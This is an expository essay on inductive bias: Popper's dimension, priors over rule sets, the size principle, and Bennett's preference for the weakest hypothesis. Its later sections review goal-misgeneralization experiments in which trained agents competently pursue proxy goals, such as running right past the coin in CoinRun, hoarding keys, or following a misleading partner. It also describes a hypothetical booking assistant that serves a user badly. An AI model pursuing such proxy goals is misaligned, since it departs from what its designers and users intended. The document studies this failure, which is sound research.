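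### Popper's dimension and the VC dimension

Popper's dimension resembles the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which Haussler used to measure the strength of an inductive bias. Both are low when a few observations can rule out an entire class of hypotheses. David Corfield, Bernhard Schölkopf and Vladimir Vapnik compared them in a 2009 article and found that they differ in some respects.

For Popper, a theory has dimension d if it is compatible with every set of d observations but some set of d + 1 can refute it. The VC dimension of a set of hypotheses, by contrast, is at least d if they can label even one set of d instances in every possible way.

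The VC dimension and Popper's dimension differ for the four rules about the coin (accept always, never, with the coin, or without it). Together, the rules label the pair "both" and "right-hand end only" in all four possible ways, so their VC dimension is two. But no rule accepts "both" and rejects "coin only", because the character is touching the coin in each. Two observations can therefore refute the whole class, so its dimension in Popper's sense is one.

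The gap can be much larger if we estimate dimension by counting free parameters, as Popper did for curves. A standard example in learning theory is the class of rules that label each number x by whether sin(ax) is positive. The class has only one adjustable parameter, a, but its VC dimension is infinite. For any number of suitably spaced points, each possible labelling fits some value of a, so data at those points could never refute the class.

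The dimensions also serve different purposes. The VC dimension supports PAC guarantees, whereas Popper wanted testability only as a guide to which theories are worth testing and denied that it made a theory more likely to be true. His dimension doesn't distinguish the coin from the right-hand end any better than the VC dimension does, because the four rules about the right-hand end also have dimension one in his sense.

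### Rule sets and contents

Two hypotheses that look different can have exactly the same content, so the number of hypotheses depends on whether one counts formulations or contents. Tiwari, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data*, measured how much the two counts can differ, using a historical network of 15 Florentine families connected by 20 marriages. Each marriage gives two possible rules, one in each direction, of the form "if family X is marked, mark family Y". A hypothesis is any subset of these 40 rules, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible rule sets, or about 1.1 trillion. The Medici start marked, and the content of a rule set is the set of families that end up marked.

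These rule sets have only 4,104 distinct contents. For example, to mark exactly the Medici, the Salviati and the Pazzi, a rule set needs the rules leading from the Medici to the Salviati and from the Salviati to the Pazzi, and must leave out any rule that leads from these three families to a fourth. Every combination of the remaining rules gives the same result. Specifying a content takes only about 12 bits, compared with 40 for a rule set.

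A learner that gives every rule set the same prior probability strongly prefers some contents to others, because some contents come from many more rule sets. Tiwari and colleagues calculated how this affects a learner that predicts, family by family, which ones are marked. They measured the total penalty, in bits, for giving the correct answers less than full probability. With a uniform prior over contents, the penalty is 12 bits whatever the target is. With a uniform prior over rule sets, it ranges from 6 to 20 bits, averages 14.35 over all the contents, and exceeds 12 for 79 per cent of them. If the target comes from a randomly chosen rule set, however, the learner with the rule-set prior does better, with an average penalty of 9.81 bits, because its preference matches the way the target arose.

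The same pattern appeared when they flipped one label in ten at random. Both learners now lowered the weight of a hypothesis after each error instead of discarding it. When the target was a random content, the learner with the content prior made 21.6 more mistakes over 300 rounds than the best hypothesis in hindsight, and the one with the rule-set prior made 25.0 more. When a random rule set produced the target, they made 21.6 and 17.8 more, respectively. A learner that discarded every contradicted hypothesis, as candidate elimination does, emptied its version space in every run. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper held that an apparent counterexample may be an error of observation, so scientists must decide whether to accept it before they reject a theory.

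Many settings of a neural network's parameters likewise produce the same behaviour, so a prior that gives every setting equal probability can still make some behaviours much more probable than others. Anyone who estimates the goals of future AI systems by counting possibilities also has to specify what they are counting.

In the coin game, this kind of redundancy can break the tie between "C" and "R". Suppose a learner can switch on any combination of three rules, which reward states with both features, states with the coin, and states at the right-hand end. All seven non-empty rule sets fit the training data. One has the content "C and R", two have "C", two have "R" and two have "C or R". Now add a fourth rule that rewards touching the right-hand wall, which happens exactly when the character is at the right-hand end. Fifteen rule sets now fit, of which two have the content "C" and six have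 the content "R". A uniform prior over rule sets therefore makes "R" three times as probable as "C", only because the learner has two rules that express "R".

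## The number game: choosing the narrowest concept or the broadest

A few positive examples usually fit both a narrow concept and a broad one. A child who hears the word "dog" only when a dalmatian is present could take it to mean dalmatians, dogs or animals. Carnap's methods choose between such concepts using prior weights on the possibilities. A learner can also use an assumption about how the examples were chosen. Two lines of research make different assumptions about this, and one recommends the narrowest concept in the version space while the other recommends the broadest.

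### What people infer from four numbers

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum studied the choice with a number game. He asked eight people to imagine short computer programs that accept or reject any number from 1 to 100 according to a simple concept, such as "x is odd" or "x is between 30 and 45". On each trial, participants saw one or more randomly chosen numbers that the program accepted. They then rated the probability that it would accept each of 30 test numbers.

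| Examples | How people judged other numbers |
|---|---|
| 16 | Fairly similar ratings for most; 8 above 9 and 6, and 17 above 87 |
| 60 | Fairly similar ratings for most; 50 above 51, and 63 above 43 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | Near 1 for powers of two, near 0 for the rest |
| 60, 80, 10, 30 | Near 1 for multiples of ten, near 0 for the rest |
| 16, 23, 19, 20 | Falling with distance, and below 0.5 more than 2 or 3 beyond the examples |
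| 60, 52, 57, 55 | The same gradual fall |

People did not commit to one rule after seeing one example, but after four they chose either a single rule or a range of numbers. The examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 fit "even numbers" as well as "powers of two", so the data alone don't determine the rule. Tenenbaum describes the preferred rules as roughly the most specific ones that include all the examples and are also psychologically simple.

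### The size principle

Tenenbaum's explanation uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability of the observed examples if the hypothesis is true. He assumes that the examples are random draws from the concept itself. If a hypothesis h accepts |h| numbers, each of them has a chance of 1/|h| of being drawn. The likelihood of n independent examples is therefore

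P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ,

or zero if h rejects any of them. When two hypotheses both fit, the data favour the smaller by the ratio of their sizes to the power n. This is the size principle, which Tenenbaum had also applied to learning rectangular regions from points inside them.

There are 50 even numbers between 1 and 100 but only six powers of two from 2 to 64. The single example 16 favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. The four examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 favour it by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. If the program accepted every even number, four random examples would be very unlikely to all be powers of two.

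The advantage is much smaller when the competing hypotheses have similar sizes. The interval from 16 to 23 contains eight numbers and the interval from 15 to 24 contains ten, so the examples 16, 23, 19 and 20 favour the narrower one by only (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4 to 1. Many intervals therefore stay plausible, and Tenenbaum's model averages their predictions, weighted by each interval's probability. The average falls gradually with distance from the examples, as people's ratings did.

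The model had 5,083 hypotheses, some about mathematical properties and the rest about intervals. It accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74 per cent, because its generalisations did not narrow as examples accumulated. Another version, which like Find-S always chose the smallest hypothesis that fitted, accounted for 47 per cent. It generalised too little when people had seen one number or a cluster of similar ones.

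The size principle also needs an inductive bias. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" contains exactly the four examples, so the data are (6/4)⁴, or about 5, times as likely under it as under "powers of two". People ignore this hypothesis, and Tenenbaum's hypothesis space leaves it out. If the space contained every set of numbers, all equally probable at the start, the most probable hypothesis would always be the set of examples seen so far.

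### Five rewarded states

Suppose that the rewarded end states in the coin game are drawn at random from the states the goal accepts, with each type equally likely. Five rewarded states, all with both features, then have a likelihood of 1 under "C and R", the narrowest goal, which accepts only one type. The likelihood is 1/32 under "C" or under "R", which accept two types each, and 1/243 under "C or R", the broadest, which accepts three. If the four goals were equally probable at the start, "C and R" now has a probability of 94 per cent, and the probability that a coin-only state would earn a reward has fallen from 50 per cent to about 3 per cent.

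"C" and "R" remain tied because they have the same size. As with Carnap's measures, recording three positions in the level instead of two breaks the tie. "C" then accepts three end states and "R" two, so the data favour "R" by (3/2)ⁿ, which is about 8 to 1 after five rewarded states and 3,300 to 1 after twenty. The change in vocabulary made a fixed difference to content, a fraction of a bit, but here its effect grows with every example, even though the examples are all alike.

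All these advantages disappear if the examples are chosen independently of the concept. Suppose the layout of the levels determines where attempts end, and the goal only determines which end states earn rewards. An end state with both features then has the same probability q whatever the goal is. All four goals accept it, so five such states have likelihood q⁵ under each goal, and the likelihood ratio between any two goals is 1. Psychologists call this assumption of independence weak sampling, and Tenenbaum's assumption strong sampling.

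### Which assumption people make

Strong and weak sampling are the ends of a scale in the account of Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*. A learner may suspect that some examples are near-copies of others. Someone who tries three similar Australian beers has learned less about the strength of beer in general than three independent draws would show. They therefore give each example that fits h the likelihood

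(1 − θ)/|X| + θ/|h|,

where |X| is the number of possible cases and θ is the probability that the example is strongly sampled. With θ = 0.5 in the coin game, five rewarded states favour "C and R" over "C or R" by about 45 to 1 instead of 243 to 1.

To estimate θ, they asked 22 students about the temperatures at which a bacterium survives, the soil acidity that gives a flower its colour, and the hours when an animal forages. Each problem started with a small sample that grew twice. Under strong sampling, extra examples inside the same range should make people less willing to generalize beyond it, while under weak sampling they should have no effect. Willingness fell by only 2.3 percentage points on average at each step. The estimates of θ varied widely between people and tended towards weak sampling in two of the three problems.

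In a second experiment, people imagined exploring the tropics. Some read that a local guide had given them delicious fruit, which suggests strong sampling, and others that they had gathered the fruit themselves more or less at random. The pattern of examples affected how people generalized, but the story did not. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found somewhat more sensitivity to sampling. People followed the size principle more often when he made strong sampling explicit, but not consistently. The number game is therefore a favourable case for the size principle, because participants knew that the examples were random draws from the concept.

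### Bennett's case for the weakest hypothesis

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, recommends the other end of the version space. His rule, which he calls Bennett's razor, is that "explanations should be no more specific than necessary". His main target is the common view that the shortest hypothesis is the one most likely to generalize. The argument depends on several definitions:

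- A vocabulary is a finite set of facts, each true or false in a given state of the world. A statement is a set of these facts that can all be true together.
- The extension of a statement is the set of all statements that contain it. Its weakness is the size of that extension, and its description length is the number of facts in it.
- A task consists of situations, which are incomplete descriptions, and the correct decisions, which are the right ways to complete them. A model of the task is a statement that permits exactly the correct decisions in those situations.
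- A task is a child of another, its parent, if the parent includes all its situations and correct decisions and adds further situations.

The learner sees the child task, picks one of that task's models, and succeeds if the chosen model is also a model of the parent task. Bennett assumes all tasks are equally likely.

He proves this by counting possible parents. All models of the child permit the same decisions in the situations seen so far, so they differ only in the decisions they permit elsewhere. If there are N decisions elsewhere, the parent might require any subset of them, which gives 2ᴺ possibilities. A model that permits k of those decisions accommodates 2ᵏ of the subsets. Its probability of generalizing is therefore 2ᵏ/2ᴺ, which is highest for the model with the largest extension.

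For the coin game, we can treat the coin-only and end-only states as the two unseen decisions, which have four possible subsets. The third column below gives the share of these subsets that each goal accommodates, which is what Bennett's proof counts. The last column gives the share that each goal matches exactly.

| Goal | Likelihood of five rewarded states, strong sampling | Subsets accommodated | Subsets matched exactly |
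|---|---|---|---|
| "C and R" | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| "C" | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| "R" | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| "C or R" | 1/243 | 1 | 1/4 |

The second and third columns rank the goals in opposite orders, partly because they make different assumptions about where the data come from. Under strong sampling, the absence of coin-only states is evidence that the goal rejects them. Bennett assumes that the unseen decisions are independent of the seen ones, so the absence of these states from training provides no evidence about the goal.

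But independence alone yields only the tie in the last column, the same tie that stops Mitchell's unbiased learner from generalizing. The preference for broad hypotheses comes from how the proof counts success. It counts "C or R" as successful when neither unseen state is acceptable, although "C or R" would accept both. Under Bennett's own, stricter definition, a model must not permit any incorrect decision. The preference follows if forbidding a required decision counts as a failure and permitting a wrong one does not.

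That condition is reasonable for some problems. *The Wrong Razor* (2026), a later statement of Bennett's theory, describes a correct policy's weakness as the number of further commitments compatible with it. It shows that the weakest correct policy is optimal when unseen requirements are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability stays the same if we swap them around. A person who expects new requirements but doesn't know which ones benefits from keeping as many options open as possible.

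The uniform distribution over tasks can also be disputed. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, defends it by arguing that goals involve value judgements and that the environment does not favour any goal over another. But the tasks an agent meets usually come from people or natural selection. The same paper argues that both shape the vocabularies in which organisms and computers represent the world, so that statements useful for their goals are short. If so, the tasks that matter in practice are far from uniformly distributed. Bennett acknowledges that other rules can do better on particular combinations of child and parent.

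### Weakness against description length

When one statement contains another, the shorter statement is also the weaker, so choosing the shortest and choosing the weakest give the same answer. The two rules can disagree when neither statement contains the other. In Bennett's counterexample, a hypothesis with the single fact z fits two of the six complete descriptions of the world, while a hypothesis with the two facts j and k fits four. Both are models of the training task, so choosing the shortest gives z and choosing the weakest gives "j and k".

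He compared the two rules on binary arithmetic. Each example was a string of eight bits, four for the input and four for the result of an addition or a multiplication. The full task had 16 strings, and the learner had to restore one bit deleted from each. The learner saw some of the strings and chose either the weakest or the shortest hypothesis that fitted them. It succeeded only if it reproduced the full set of 16 exactly.

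| Strings seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

Bennett reports that the weakest hypothesis generalized at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest. Both ends of that range come from trials with six strings, where neither hypothesis generalized often. With ten or fourteen strings, the ratio was between two and three.

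This test is stricter than the proof, because a hypothesis failed if it permitted wrong answers. A list of only the training strings would have failed every time, since it has no answer for the other inputs. A hypothesis that permitted any answer to the unseen sums would also have failed, despite being weaker than the successful ones. The weakest hypothesis can only have succeeded because the search did not include anything so permissive. As with the number game, the result depended partly on a restriction on the hypotheses. The experiment also used just two kinds of arithmetic, so it does not test the claim about a uniform distribution over tasks.

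Supporters of short descriptions can object that length alone is not their criterion. According to *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024), minimizing the length of the hypothesis by itself leads to an over-general model that fits the data badly. The standard criterion adds the cost of encoding the data with the help of the hypothesis. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) writes the total as

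C(h, E) = −log₂ P(h) − log₂ P(E | h),

where E stands for the examples. Under strong sampling, the second term is n log₂ |h|, which is the size principle in bits. Five rewarded states in the coin game cost nothing to encode under "C and R" and 7.9 bits under "C or R", and 2 to the power 7.9 is about 243. This objection has less force against the arithmetic experiment. Every candidate there restored the deleted bits of the training strings correctly, so the second term differs between candidates only if the message must also convey which strings appeared.

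Bennett's deeper objection is that description length depends on the code. *The Wrong Razor* shows that, for any finite set of hypotheses, every prior that gives each of them some probability is a simplicity prior for some code, to within a factor of two. The code gives more probable hypotheses shorter codewords. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in Solomonoff induction, which gives shorter programs higher prior probability. It cites a remedy proposed by Ebtekar and colleagues, which is to measure the length of a program that has access to all the information that already exists.

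Weakness depends on the vocabulary, though not on codes. If the level has three positions instead of two, "C" accepts more end states than "R", so a preference for weakness favours "C" while the size principle favours "R".

### An agent that gathers its own experience

A reinforcement learning agent is in much the same position as the traveller who gathers fruit. Its policy and the environment determine which states it reaches, and the reward function then labels them. The probability of a training history is the product of the probability of each action given what has happened so far, the probability of each resulting state, and a factor for each reward that is 1 if the reward agrees with the goal and 0 if it doesn't. Only the reward factors depend on the goal, and they all equal 1 for every goal that fits, so all the goals that fit the rewards have the same likelihood, as under weak sampling.

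This remains true late in training, when almost every attempt succeeds and the end states look like samples from the goal. They look that way because the agent has learned from earlier rewards, which the calculation already includes. Treating the later successes as further evidence for a narrow goal would count those rewards twice.

Demonstrations by a person pursuing the goal come closer to strong sampling, because the demonstrator's goal affects which states appear. Even these would not produce the ratio of 243 to 1 in the training levels, because coin-only and end-only states are impossible there. Each of the four goals accepts exactly one of the states that can occur, so each has an effective size of 1. The narrow goal gains an advantage only if a demonstrator with a broader goal could have ended up in a different state.

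Bennett's count does not suit the coin-game agent well either, because the agent has to bring about one acceptable end state, not list them all. Suppose a new level lets it reach the coin or the right-hand end, but not both. If the four possible sets of acceptable states are equally probable, an agent that heads for the coin succeeds half the time, whether its goal is "C" or "C or R". When only one of the two is within reach, the broader goal always gives the agent something to pursue, but this helps only if pursuing an unwanted outcome does less harm than missing a wanted one.

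So neither rule follows from the way such an agent learns, and "C" and "R" have equal likelihoods anyway. A language model is different, because its training penalizes it for assigning probability to text that does not appear. A model that spread its predictions evenly over the 50 even numbers would have a loss of 5.6 bits on each power of two it encountered, compared with 2.6 bits for a model that spread them evenly over only the six powers of two. Bennett suggests that language models may fabricate so readily because their training minimizes this kind of loss without also maximizing weakness, but he does not test this idea.

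The penalty applies only to text that the model has to predict. When developers train a model on questions and answers but score only the answers, a narrow range of questions creates no penalty. A rule that covers just those questions and a rule that covers all questions predict the same answers in training, so their likelihoods are equal.

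## CoinRun and Keys-and-Chests: proxies that matched the reward in training

Logical content and likelihood leave "C" and "R" tied in the coin game, unless the choice of vocabulary favours one of them, so finding out which goal a neural network adopts takes an experiment. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) published what they believed were the first demonstrations of agents competently pursuing the wrong goal. In the expanded 2022 version, Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization. The team trained agents on video games in which a proxy, a target other than the intended one, matched the reward throughout training. They then changed the games so that the proxy no longer matched the reward.

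### Moving the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. The only reward comes from taking the coin. A level ends when the character takes the coin or hits an obstacle, or after 1,000 steps. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps, then tested it in levels with the coin at a random but reachable place. The agent still dodged obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

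Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but the coin often lies on the way, so an agent can get it without seeking it. A baseline policy that ignored the screen and switched at random between three kinds of rightward move got the coin in 55.50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's extra 3.63 percentage points plausibly came from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The wrong goal does not explain every miss, because an agent they trained to seek the coin still missed it in 28.3 per cent of levels.

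Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to check whether their agent was collecting it by accident. The agent's average reward hardly changed, which suggests that it had collected the visible coins by accident too.

### What running past the coin rules out

A capable agent with the goal "C" would take the coin, so running past it is strong evidence against "C". In one of Armstrong and colleagues' levels, the character ended up jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it, whereas an agent with the goal "C" would have gone back.

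"C and R" can be read in two ways. If it means "collect the coin and reach the end", a competent agent with this goal would pick up the coin on its way, so running past the coin rules out this goal. If it describes a single end state, as in the coin game, the test level contains no such state, and an agent with this goal would have no reason to prefer right to left. It would choose right ten times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, but the trained agent reliably ran right.

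"C or R" is harder to exclude. An agent with this goal succeeds when it reaches the right-hand wall, so the character that stayed there fits "C or R" as well as "R". Passing a coin on the way without taking it is also weak evidence against "C or R". Koch and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.999, which makes a success 100 steps sooner worth only about 10 per cent more, and climbing to a ledge for the coin might risk more than that.

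The invisible coin separates the two goals better, because hiding the coin should have lowered the score if it attracted the agent at all. A more direct test would block the way to the end and leave the coin within reach. The agent would then go for the coin if its goal were "C or R", but not if its goal were "R".

Langosco and colleagues also examined the actor and the critic, two parts of the network that their algorithm trains together. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward lies ahead, which lets the algorithm judge whether an action turned out better than expected. In 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Those estimates match "R" and are evidence against "C or R".

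They then replaced the end wall with one that the character could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent continued through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. "R" therefore covers at least two goals, "be at the wall" and "go as far right as possible". Training never distinguished between them, and the actor and the critic learned different ones. Two features were too few to show this difference, and further tests could split "go as far right as possible" into more goals.

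### A few coins out of place

Koch and colleagues also trained agents on sets of levels in which 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent had a randomly placed coin. Even at 2 per cent, agents ran past the coin to the end only about a third as often as before. They did so less often as the share of levels with a randomly placed coin grew, although more characters died or got stuck.

Candidate elimination could narrow the hypotheses to "C" with two such attempts. A rewarded coin in mid-level eliminates "R" and "C and R", and an unrewarded arrival at the end eliminates "C or R". Reinforcement learning does not guarantee this result, because it acts on behaviour rather than on hypotheses. An agent that always ran right would still hit many of the moved coins by accident. If it missed them as often as Armstrong and colleagues' agent did, it would lose less than 1 per cent of its total reward in the 2 per cent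 mixture.

Under the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a policy that performed close to the best could count as fully trained. Their remedy is to train for the smallest worst-case shortfall. But in CoinRun, ordinary training responded to the small loss. Two per cent of 100,000 levels is about 2,000 levels in which running right could miss the reward.

Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of coin positions. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. The goal "touch a coin in the last fifth of the level" is more specific and fits that training equally well, but the network did not keep the extra condition once the data had separated the coin from the end of the level.

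### Cheese in the corner

In another experiment, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they afterwards placed it at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. "Cheese" corresponds to "C" and "corner" to "R", so this agent, like the one in CoinRun, pursued the "R" goal.

The team also trained networks on mazes in which the cheese could lie anywhere in a square region at the top right, with more mixed results. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested one of these networks, whose region measured five tiles by five, in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. In the rest, it either went to the corner or reached neither.

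"Cheese or corner" comes closest of the four simple hypotheses. But if an agent had that goal and favored early success, its choice would depend on the number of steps to each target. Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese predicted the agent's choice even after they controlled for the number of steps. The adopted goal was roughly "the cheese if it looks close, otherwise the corner", which is more specific than "cheese or corner" because each target counts only in some mazes.

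The training levels may explain this mixture. The cheese could be on any free tile of the top-right region, so going to the exact corner would usually have missed it. The agent had to head for the top right and then find the cheese nearby. It never had to cross a maze to reach cheese far from the corner.

### Keys with nothing left to open

In Keys-and-Chests, the agent moves through a maze and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Opening a chest uses up a key, and picking up a key earns nothing. Koch and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

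With four keys and eight chests, an agent can earn at most four rewards, and it needs every key to do so. With eight keys and four chests it can still earn four, but half the keys are useless. At least three goals produce good behaviour in training:

- Open chests, and collect keys only as needed for that.
- Collect every key, and open chests too.
- Collect keys until there are enough for the remaining chests.

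The trained agent behaved most like one whose goal was to collect every key. It went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys that the game displays in a corner of the screen.

Under this goal, both key pickups and opened chests count as success, so it is more general than the intended one. Unlike "R" in CoinRun, it contradicts the rewards in training, since every key pickup went unrewarded. Training still produced it because pursuing it led to well-rewarded behaviour, as with the shields in Shah and colleagues' monster world. The agent there did not always prefer shields, and agents trained on episodes of 100 steps instead of 25 saw enough monster-free play to avoid overvaluing them.

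### Trees, partners and sums

Shah and colleagues trained a tree-cutting agent continuously, with no resets and no separate test. The agent moved around a ten-by-ten grid with ten trees and earned a point for each tree it chopped. New trees grew more slowly when fewer were left. The chance of a new tree was about 0.29 with nine standing, 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none.

At first the agent chopped so clumsily that it could hardly run out of trees. Its experience fitted "chop as fast as possible", "chop only when trees are plentiful" and every rule in between. As it got better at chopping, it destroyed all the trees in most of its 256 parallel copies of the world, then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop readily when seven or more trees stood and hardly at all when fewer did. The agent had started with something close to "always chop", which applies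 to any number of trees from one to ten and is therefore more general than the later rule, which applies only to seven to ten.

This is a weaker case than CoinRun. An agent that aimed at a lasting supply of wood, but had not yet learned that bare ground stays bare, would have acted much the same way. Shah and colleagues' definition requires the system to have the capabilities needed for the intended goal, and this agent took a long time to show them.

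Their expert-following agent came from an existing project, not an attempt to produce a failure. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, and it could observe the reward for each correct visit and the penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present for part of the episode. Three goals therefore fitted the training data: visiting the spheres in the correct order, visiting them in the partner's order, and following the partner only until doing so brings penalties.

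Shah and colleagues then gave the agent a partner that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it, was penalized repeatedly, and scored far below a random policy. "Correct order" and "partner's order" are related in the same way as "C" and "R", since each accepts visits that the other rejects. The result is evidence against "correct order", but an agent that accepted either kind of visit might also have followed the partner, because it had no other guide to the order.

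The last example uses a language model and no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as "j + o − 6". Each expression had two unknowns, and the computer in the dialogue asked for both values before answering. Given one or three unknowns, Gopher usually asked the right number of questions, which rules out the rule "always ask two". Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was. The rule that fits these results is "ask about every unknown, and ask at least one question".

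| Environment | Intended goal | Adopted goal | Adopted goal compared with the intended one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Touch the coin | Go right | Neither is more general |
| Maze, cheese always in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Neither is more general |
| Keys-and-Chests | Open chests | Collect keys and open chests | More general |
| Monster world | Apples, and shields while monsters remain | Apples, and shields even afterwards | More general |
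| Trees, early in training | Chop when trees are plentiful | Chop at nearly every opportunity | More general |
| Spheres with a partner | Follow the correct order | Follow the partner's order | Neither is more general |
| Sums | Ask only about unknowns | Ask at least one question | More general |

None of these systems adopted a goal narrower than the intended one. The definition of goal misgeneralization may explain this. An agent with the goal "touch a coin that is at the right-hand end" would have nothing to pursue after the coin moved. It might wander or stand still, and researchers would record a loss of capability rather than goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues also say they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the collection is weak evidence of how often it happens.

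### Why these goals and not the intended ones

Koch and colleagues suggest that a proxy has an advantage if it is simpler than the intended goal, easier to predict, or denser, meaning that it gives feedback more often. They apply the idea of density to Keys-and-Chests. The critic learns that a character with a key is likely to earn a reward soon, so picking up a key raises the critic's estimate, and the algorithm strengthens the action that led to it even though no reward has arrived. In training the estimate was right because there was always a chest for the key. But a skilled agent in those mazes opens one chest for each key, so keys come sooner than rewards but no more often.

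The density of feedback explains less in CoinRun. During training, the character reached the coin and the end of the level at the same moment, so the goal "be at the wall" gives no more feedback than "touch the coin". "Go right" gives more than either, because each step either gains ground or doesn't. The actor's behaviour at the permeable wall fits this explanation, but the critic's estimates do not.

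Agents could also favour "go right" because it doesn't require recognising a small object, though the network was able to detect coins when doing so helped earn rewards, since agents that met a few moved coins learned to pursue them. Ease of perception better explains the behaviour of the expert-following agent. Its developers separately trained the network to predict the partner's position, so it learned to track the partner whether or not that brought rewards.

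Koch and colleagues' main explanation for CoinRun and the cheese maze is that the proxy is simple in terms of actions, since the agent only has to keep moving in one direction. This is more convincing for CoinRun than for the maze, where reaching the corner takes a different series of turns each time.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an online essay, conjectures a broader version, in which a simple goal fixes fewer of a network's parameters and leaves the rest free, so the settings that produce it form a region with more dimensions. In a space of three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface and fixing two leaves a line, which a search is less likely to hit. The conjecture would favour "go to the end" over "pick up the coin and go to the end", but it does not obviously favour "R" over "C", since each mentions one feature. Gopher's behaviour counts against simplicity as a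 general answer, because the rule that describes it, "ask about every unknown, and ask at least one question", is the intended rule with an extra clause.

A comment on the essay suggests looking at the order in which a network learns things. A beginner in CoinRun that happens to run right starts to earn rewards, and once it succeeds in nearly every level, little error remains from which it could learn about the coin. The tree-cutting agent shows such an order directly, since it learned to chop first and learned restraint only because its success had produced new evidence. A CoinRun agent that trains with the coin at the end never gets such evidence. Support for this explanation in CoinRun is indirect, because these experiments did not vary what the agent learned first.

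### Was there a right answer to miss?

Some AI safety researchers object that the word "misgeneralization" suggests that the training data determined a right answer and the learner got it wrong. The CoinRun data did not determine one. Koch and colleagues grant that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to single out the coin, but reply that this is what makes the problem difficult. Their original name for it, "objective robustness failure", did not mention generalization.

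Defenders of the word say they are judging the result against what the designers intended, much as a programmer calls a program's behaviour wrong when it departs from the plan. Shah and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking assistant that infers how much a customer, Alice, cares about price, stopovers and night flights from two of her past choices. Any weights with a strong enough dislike of stopovers reproduce both choices. The assistant happens to settle on weights that also favour expensive night flights, so it books the worst flight on offer. It is wrong about Alice because she dislikes night flights, even though her two choices did not reveal this.

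This reply does not cover another part of the objection. "Misgeneralization" suggests that a system has a single concept and applies it wrongly to new cases. A system might instead have several goals that balance one another during training. The key-collecting agent looks like this, since its interest in keys did no harm while keys were scarce. So does the maze agent that went to the cheese when it was nearby and to the corner otherwise. The difference affects how to fix the system, because examples of borderline cases could correct a single concept, but a mixture of goals needs training that makes one of them prevail.

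### Goals or reflexes

A sceptic could deny that these agents have goals at all. Koch and colleagues' networks had no memory, so they chose each move from the current image alone. The CoinRun agent may simply have a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles, which would also explain why it went through the permeable wall. One can also attribute a goal to any behaviour by inventing a reward function that rewards exactly that behaviour. Koch and colleagues exclude such empty goals by requiring that attributing a goal to a system help predict its behaviour.

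Langosco and colleagues try to meet this requirement by including in their definition a calculation that compares a goal-directed agent with a device following a fixed rule. They took the method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) and tested it on a 20-by-20 grid. The agents aimed for a particular square, with some random moves. The devices followed a fixed table that gave an action for each type of cell they might face (empty, wall, start or goal).

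They wrote rules to generate different kinds of path. Paths that led to the goal's old location after it had moved counted as an agent's with a probability of 0.9999, the same as paths that led to the correct location. Other paths imitated a policy that had memorized one route, wandering at random until they reached that route and then following it. These counted as an agent's with a probability of only 0.067.

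The calculation therefore distinguishes a wrong goal from a loss of skill, at least on paths built to illustrate the difference. It does not settle whether the CoinRun agent pursues a goal or is a device, because the result depends on which devices one allows. The devices in the trial could respond only to the cell in front of them, so they were weak alternative explanations. A richer set would include "move right and jump at obstacles", which predicts most CoinRun play about as well as the goal of getting as far right as possible.

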